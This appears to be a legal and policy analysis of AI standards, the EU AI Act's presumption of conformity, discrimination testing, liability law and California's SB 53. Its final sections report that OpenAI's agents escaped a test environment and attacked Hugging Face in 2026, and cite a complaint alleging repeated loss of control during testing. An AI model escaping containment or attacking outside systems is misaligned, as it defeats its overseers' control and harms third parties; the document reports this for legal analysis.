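A company can also follow a standard honestly and competently and still fail to meet the law, if the standard was written for a different purpose. The clearest example in AI so far is ISO/IEC 42001, which the European Commission ruled unsuitable for the quality management duty in Article 17 of the AI Act. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in the concept of risk and the overall objective of the management system.

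International management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The effect can be good or bad, and the organisation chooses the objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and the relevant harms are to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose the firm's CV-screening tool wrongly rejects many older applicants, but few of them find out why and hardly any sue. If the firm's objectives are growth and a good reputation, the problem may have little effect on them, and a manager could reasonably rank it near the bottom of her list. Under the Act's definition, it belongs near the top because the harm is likely and affects people's livelihoods.

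ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation manage AI responsibly while pursuing its own goals, whereas a quality management system under Article 17 must ensure that the provider complies with the Act.

The international standard requires companies to assess how their AI systems may affect individuals and society, so a conscientious firm would probably identify the harm to older applicants. But the firm can record the harm, decide that it is acceptable and remain certified.

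The ruling compares two documents, so it does not show that certified companies sell worse AI than others, and nobody was harmed. But companies can still advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a customer may not know that the Commission has refused to treat it as a sign of compliance.

### An emotion recognition system assessed by its developers

Published accounts of a complete AI assessment that include the test results are rare. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) provides one for software that recognises emotions from faces. The software is part of RIOT, an art installation that uses a webcam to detect a visitor's emotion and changes the plot of a film in response. The AI Act bans some uses of emotion recognition and classifies the rest as high-risk.

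No harmonised standard was available, so the assessors used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire covering six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For lack of time, they assessed only reliability and fairness, leaving out other areas with a similar level of risk.

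They first rebuilt the original software, which its developers no longer maintained. Then they looked for faults, built an improved version and assessed it against the catalogue. Both versions classify faces as angry, fearful, calm or surprised.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | About 1,700 parameters | More than 300,000 parameters |
| Images, before artificial variations | 20,940 | 23,630 |
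| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Confidence in its answers | 27% | 79% |
| Results by sex, race and age | None | Available |

The assessment helped. The original data had no labels for sex, race or age, so nobody could check whether the software worked equally well across these groups. The catalogue's questions on fairness led the developers to add these labels and more images. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the developers tested the two versions on different sets of images and also replaced most of the model's design.

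Technical testing found that the original model's confidence was only 27%, which the original documentation had not mentioned. A model with no idea which of the four possible answers was right would give each one 25%. The original model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread its confidence over the four answers, was 1.38, almost the maximum of 1.39. Autischer and colleagues conclude that the reported accuracy had hidden an unreliable model.

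That conclusion is only partly right. Confidence is useful when it matches how often a model is correct. The original model was underconfident, as it was correct about twice as often as its confidence implied. The improved version was 79% confident and 68% accurate, so it was overconfident on average. The developers count the rise in confidence as an improvement. An assessor who used high confidence as a criterion would reward overconfidence, which can be more dangerous than underconfidence if people act on the answers.

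The improved version passed both parts of the assessment. Its accuracy exceeded the minimum of 60%, and the developers judged the differences between groups acceptable. It was correct for 70% of women and 66% of men. By race, accuracy ranged from nearly 70% for white people to 62% for African Americans. It was correct more than 68% of the time for people under 70, but only 45.6% of the time for people aged 70 and over.

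The developers disclosed this last gap. They said they could not find more training images of people that old, and that older people were not the main audience for the installation. They added that the gap would have to be fixed before the software could be certified for other uses. Leaving the gap is sensible for an art installation, where the worst result is probably showing the wrong film scene. But in a hospital, the same software would be wrong about older patients more often than right, and a buyer who saw only "passed for fairness" would have no reason to suspect it.

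The study covers one small system and two areas of a catalogue that has no legal status under the AI Act. The people who built the software also decided whether it passed, though the Act relies on self-assessment for most high-risk systems too. The study's main value is that it reports the numbers for each group, which a certificate alone would not show. Anyone who disagrees with the verdict can therefore see what it was based on.

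### Fair data and unfair decisions

In the emotion recognition study, the software's weaker performance on older people became visible only when the developers measured its answers by age group. The AI Act does not clearly require this kind of test for most high-risk systems. *It's complicated*, a 2025 analysis of the Act's rules on discrimination, traces the problem to the wording of two articles.

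Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. It concerns what goes into the system. Article 15 deals with biased outputs, but only through its rule on feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale, so the rule does not cover a CV-screening tool that stays fixed after sale.

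Suppose the firm has assembled excellent data. People over 50 appear in the right proportion, and every record is accurate. The firm then trains the tool to predict how long a new employee will stay, because its customers dislike repeating the hiring process. Older people retire sooner, so the tool gives them lower scores. Now 200 qualified younger people and 200 qualified older people apply:

| | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
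|---|---|---|
| Qualified people who apply | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified people on the shortlist | 150 | 90 |
| Unqualified people on the shortlist | 50 | 30 |
| Share of qualified people who reach the shortlist | 75% | 45% |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 75% | 75% |

Checking who is represented in the data would not reveal the bias, because it comes from the firm's choice of what to predict. A more thorough examination might show that length of service depends on age. However, the Act does not define bias, and *It's complicated* notes that methods for finding it are much better developed for outputs than for input data.

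Testing the decisions would not be enough if the firm could choose its own measure. The tool plainly disadvantages older people by the measure in the fourth row of the table, but treats both groups alike by the measure in the last row. Researchers use the term "fairness hacking" for picking the measure that makes a system look fair. A standard could prevent this by specifying the measure for hiring tools, but the committee would then have to make the political choice that legislators avoided.

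The gap in the Act is narrower than it appears from Articles 10 and 15 alone. Article 9 requires providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. Their technical documentation must also cover the measures they used to check for potentially discriminatory effects. A standard on risk management could therefore require tests of a system's decisions. Whether the firm has to run such tests may depend on which standard it follows. A presumption of conformity with Article 10 alone would not show whether its shortlists are discriminatory.

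Ordinary discrimination law also applies to the decisions, so the firm could meet every data requirement in a cited standard and still discriminate illegally.

### Boilers, and how often standards fail

Steam boiler codes are the best-known example of standards that coincided with a large gain in safety. According to industry histories, North America had at least 10,000 boiler explosions between 1870 and 1910, about 250 a year. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts then made boiler rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with a model code, dated 1914, that states and cities wrote into their laws.

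Between 1992 and 2001, the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which brings together the officials who enforce these rules, recorded 127 deaths in accidents with boilers and other pressure equipment. That is about 13 a year, less than a quarter of the deaths in the Brockton explosion alone, even though modern equipment often works at far higher pressures. The Board attributed 83% of the accidents to human oversight or lack of knowledge, such as letting the water run low or repairing a boiler badly. By then, the design rules seem to have dealt with most of the danger that design can remove.

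The code was not the only reason boilers became safer. Steel and welding improved, and many factories replaced their steam engines with electric motors. Insurers inspected boilers because they had to pay for explosions. Above all, states made the code compulsory and sent inspectors to examine boilers during manufacture and in use. The boiler record is therefore good evidence for a precise standard combined with legal force and independent inspection, but weaker evidence for a voluntary standard that a company applies to its own product.

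Boilers also gave engineers unusually clear feedback. Everyone could see an explosion, and engineers could often tell from the fragments which part had failed, so the committee could correct the code. But a job applicant who never gets an interview seldom learns that software rejected her, so it is much harder for a committee to find out that its fairness test is missing something.

Estimating how well a standard works requires comparing products that meet it with products that don't. The share of dangerous products that met the standard can be misleading on its own. Suppose 900 of 1,000 products meet a standard, and 20 of the 1,000 turn out to be dangerous, including 12 that met it. Most of the dangerous products met the standard, but only 1.3% of the products that met it were dangerous, compared with 8% of the others. Products that met the standard were therefore about one-sixth as likely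 to be dangerous. Part of this difference might be because careful companies are more likely to follow standards.

Accident records rarely contain all four numbers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission observed that most of the blinds in its incidents carried the warning label required by the voluntary standard, but it did not report how many met the whole standard in force when they were made. Nearly every manufacturer followed the standard, so there were also hardly any non-conforming new blinds for comparison.

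## What protection conformity gives a company when harm occurs

Suppose it is 2029, the high-risk duties apply, and the CV-screening firm has fully applied EN 18286 and a future cited standard on training data. A newspaper tests the tool and finds that it shortlists 75% of qualified younger applicants but only 45% of qualified older ones. The firm replies that its tool meets the standards. How much this helps depends on who is complaining and under which law, because the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's requirements.

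| Who acts | Target | What they must show | Effect of the presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority, alleging a breach of the AI Act | The firm | The tool fails a requirement | The authority has to disprove compliance wherever a cited standard covers the requirement |
| The same authority, under Article 82 | The firm | The tool presents a risk even though it complies | None |
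| A member state or the European Parliament | The standard | The standard does not fully satisfy the law | None, and a successful objection can end it for every company |
| A rejected applicant | Usually the employer | Facts that suggest discrimination | None, though a court may consider conformity as evidence |
| An employer that bought the tool | The firm | The tool is not what the contract promised | Not binding on the court |

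### A compliant system that still presents a risk

An authority that has good reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it. The authority can demand the documentation and the training data, and a national equality body can ask the authority to have the system tested. For a hiring system, the test might use pairs of CVs that differ only in the dates that reveal an applicant's age.

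Suppose the tool consistently gives the older version of each pair a lower score. The authority still has to connect this result to a requirement in the Act. It may fail under Article 10, because the firm's data are accurate and representative and a cited standard covers them. It has a better case under Article 9, on risk management, because no cited standard covers that article in this example and the firm should have foreseen that a tool trained to predict length of service would disadvantage people close to retirement. If the authority establishes a breach, it can order the firm to correct or withdraw the tool. The firm also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for a small or medium-sized company).

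The authority's position is weaker if the firm has also followed a cited risk management standard that, like the current draft, lets each provider decide which risks are acceptable. Article 82 covers such cases. If an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must order the firm to remove the risk, after consulting the national body that protects the right in question. The firm must then fix every copy on the EU market, and the Commission reviews whether the order was justified.

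Regulators can therefore still act against a harmful system that meets the standard, but an Article 82 order only affects what happens after it is issued. Because the firm has broken no rule, it can't be fined for breaching the high-risk requirements, and the rejected applicants receive nothing. The authority also has to defend its view that the gap between 75% and 45% is unacceptable, so an official dealing with one company would have to make the choice that legislators and the standards committee avoided.

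### Formal objections to a standard

If the standard caused the fault, other companies that follow it may be selling tools with the same fault. Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection that explains in detail why the standard does not entirely satisfy the law. The Commission consults experts and can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Rejected applicants, charities and competing companies cannot lodge an objection themselves, so they must persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

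When an authority restricts a system that breaches the AI Act, it must report whether shortcomings in a standard caused the breach. If the Commission agrees that they did, it must apply the formal objection procedure to that standard.

Germany objected to EN 474-1, the European safety standard for earth-moving machines such as excavators, arguing that its clause on the driver's field of view was inadequate. A driver who cannot see around the machine may run somebody over. In January 2015 the Commission cited the standard with a restriction that excluded the clause. Manufacturers could still use the rest of EN 474-1 to gain a presumption of conformity, but they had to prove by other means that drivers could see well enough.

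A restriction would suit an AI standard with one bad clause on bias, because companies would keep the benefit of the sound parts. But a government might find it harder to win an objection to a fairness test than to an excavator standard. Investigators can check whether an excavator's driver sees a dummy placed beside the machine, whereas the government would have to show that the fairness test falls short of a legal requirement that does not define bias.

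### *James Elliott* and the cracked youth centre

The employers who bought the screening tool may want their money back. In its 2016 judgment in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), the Court of Justice limited how much the presumption can help a seller in such a dispute.

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. Soon after the building was finished, cracks in the floors and ceilings made it unusable, because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell. The builder spent more than €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt. Irish sales law required goods to be of merchantable quality and fit for their purpose. The stone also fell under a harmonised standard, EN 13242, and EU law presumed that construction products meeting such standards were fit for use.

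The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how the standard and the presumption affected the claim. The Court of Justice first held that it could interpret the standard as part of EU law, because the standard's clauses determine whether a product gets the presumption.

But the Court also held that the presumption did not bind a national court deciding whether goods were of merchantable quality or fit for purpose under general sales law. The EU directive existed to remove barriers to trade in construction products, and it did not harmonise the terms of their sale. For the same reason, the test methods in the standard did not restrict how a buyer could prove a breach of contract.

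Both parts of the ruling would help the firm's customers. If they disagree with the firm about what a clause of the standard means, a national court can refer the question to the Court of Justice. Even if the tool met every clause, a court could find it unfit for its purpose if it leads employers into unlawful decisions. The firm could still offer its conformity as evidence of quality. The case concerned an older law on construction products, and courts have not yet applied the ruling to the AI Act. The same reasoning should hold, since Article 40 likewise limits the presumption to the Act's own requirements.

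The ruling also changed how the European Commission treats standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had since revised its template for standardisation requests and had written guidance for officials who check standards before they are cited in the Official Journal. It also moved these citations from the journal's notices section to its legislation section.

### What an applicant or a patient has to prove

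A rejected applicant would normally sue the employer, who made the decision, under discrimination law. EU employment law prohibits neutral-looking practices that disadvantage people of a particular age, unless the employer can justify them. If the applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. The firm's data could therefore be presumed to meet Article 10 even when a court presumes that its customer's decisions discriminate.

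Those facts are hard to get. In the 2012 case *Meister*, a German company had twice rejected a 45-year-old software developer born in Russia without giving her an interview or a reason. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired somebody else, or on what grounds, but that a national court could count a refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination. The AI Act improves an applicant's position because employers must tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system and, on request, explain its role in the decision.

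An applicant who sues may still recover little. In Germany, someone who would not have got the job even without discrimination can receive at most three months' pay. That gives an individual little incentive to investigate a piece of software, so enforcement depends heavily on equality bodies, trade unions or journalists who can compare many applications.

In the United States, the software company may itself be sued. Derek Mobley, who says he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through the hiring platform Workday, sued Workday instead of the employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California let his case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

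A patient whose tumour the scan-reading AI missed would instead claim under product liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant shows that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court must presume that the product was defective. The directive gives no matching presumption to a manufacturer that followed a standard. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement, but this defence is unlikely to cover a voluntary standard. The directive compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help the job applicants.

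### The AI Office and frontier models

Providers of frontier models have no cited standard to rely on, only the Code of Practice. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on them. It can:

- demand documents and information
- evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk
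- require the provider to comply with its duties
- require safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model

The Commission's power to require safeguards resembles Article 82, because it depends on the danger and not on whether the provider followed the Code. The Commission can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In setting the fine, it must take into account commitments made under the Code, so a signatory may pay less but is not immune.

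Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Office asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55. It also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other companies' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

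Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. He infers from the requests that the Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or otherwise complied with its three chapters. A request for information falls far short of a penalty and does not imply wrongdoing.

### Industry custom and official guidance in court

American courts have long held that a company cannot defend itself simply by showing that it did what its competitors did. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. A captain who had heard the warnings would have taken shelter. The tugs' owner could point out that hardly any tug companies supplied their crews with radios.

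The federal appeals court ruled against the owner in 1932. A good radio cost little compared with the barges and their cargo. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He held that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

The same reasoning would apply to the gap that GovAI found in evaluations of biological risk. If a developer never tested the version of its model available through a trusted access programme, and someone used that version to cause harm, a court could find the developer careless even if its competitors had skipped the test too. Common practice would be evidence in the developer's favour, and a formal standard agreed by independent experts would be better evidence, but neither would decide the case.

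Section 7 of Britain's Building Act 1984 sets a similar rule for approved documents, the government's practical guidance on meeting the building regulations. A builder who ignores the guidance is not liable for that reason alone. But if someone alleges a breach of the regulations, failure to follow the guidance tends to establish liability, and proof of having followed it tends to disprove liability. The court weighs this with the other evidence.

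Under this rule, a builder who follows bad guidance is still answerable for the result, whereas a manufacturer starts with a presumption in its favour. But the rule works only after someone goes to court, which was too late for the residents of Grenfell Tower. California's SB 813 gives similar weight to a private verifier's assessment.

### Safe harbours for following NIST's framework

Two US states have offered companies more protection than just letting them use conformity as evidence. Both states refer to voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework describes how an organisation can govern, map, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems, but lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

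The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in outcomes is not enough on its own to prove intent. The CV-screening firm, which wanted to predict length of service, might therefore need no safe harbour in Texas. If it did, it could escape liability by discovering the violation itself, for example through adversarial testing. An internal review would also count if the firm substantially complied with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation.

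Colorado's AI Act, as signed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems, including unintended discrimination. A company had a defence if it could prove that it had discovered and cured a violation and had otherwise complied with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 after companies objected to its burdens, so the defence is better evidence of what legislators were willing to offer than of what courts will accept.

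Under the Colorado text, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have supported a defence against a discrimination claim, whereas the European Commission has refused to let it give a firm a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Neither state accepted following the framework alone as a defence, so the risk of protecting a company for good paperwork is smaller than it seems. The company also had to find the violation and, in Colorado, cure it. This rewards a firm for running the paired-CV test before an outsider, such as a newspaper, does. Neither state's law can protect the firm against claims under federal discrimination law.

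### Penalties for breaking one's own framework

California's SB 53 penalises a large frontier developer for departing from its own safety framework but offers no safe harbour for following it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same limit applies to failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident and making a false statement about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

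SB 53's limit on fines is low for the large companies it applies to. A developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue for one violation. The EU's limit for the same company would be at least €15 million. Several violations would cost more, but SB 53 does not specify how to count them.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework under which it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assign the model one of three tiers for each risk. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers for them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI is "confident" that it complied. It published evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that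 document does not cover loss of control.

OpenAI could have made the assessments privately, so the missing tiers do not prove that it skipped them. But SB 53 requires a developer to publish summaries of its assessments and their results when it releases a model. If OpenAI made no assessments, it broke its framework, and if it made them without publishing summaries, it broke the duty to publish. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each kind of risk in each release counts separately.

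OpenAI is exposed to this claim because it made a specific promise. A company with a vaguer framework could have released the same models without breaking its word. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If such a company's model then hurt people, the attorney general could penalise it under SB 53 for a false statement or an unreported incident, but not for weak safeguards. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, notes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms.

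However, a weak framework gives no protection under other laws. SB 53's duties add to those in existing law and do not limit anyone's rights or remedies, so a company can follow its framework fully and still lose a negligence lawsuit.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California used older law after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. State officials considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The statute counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts other harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen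 it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law as the legal grounds, but not SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring. To support this claim, the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A published safety framework could also help to show that what a company told the public was untrue, since the framework is itself a public statement about how the company behaves. A breach of SB 53 might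 also count as an unlawful practice, because plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce duties in other statutes.

To prove a public nuisance, the state has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, but not that OpenAI broke a technical standard or its own framework. The complaint argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It adds that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

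Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply the state's nuisance law to a manufacturer's marketing of opioids. An attack by software still being tested differs from both cases, and OpenAI may argue that legislators, not courts, should regulate it.

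*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports the company's public response that the state seemed to be targeting it for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found. This complaint about unequal treatment may be fair, but as a defence it would resemble the tug owner's argument about radios, and a court could reply that the whole industry had been careless.

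The state wants an injunction as well as civil penalties. If it wins, a judge may have to specify how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its models during testing. The judge would then be writing some of the detailed safety requirements that SB 53 left to the developer.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but others can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (November 2026), four advocacy groups ask for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by showing that it diverted staff time to counter a threat to its mission, as long as it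 did not do this merely to prepare for the lawsuit.
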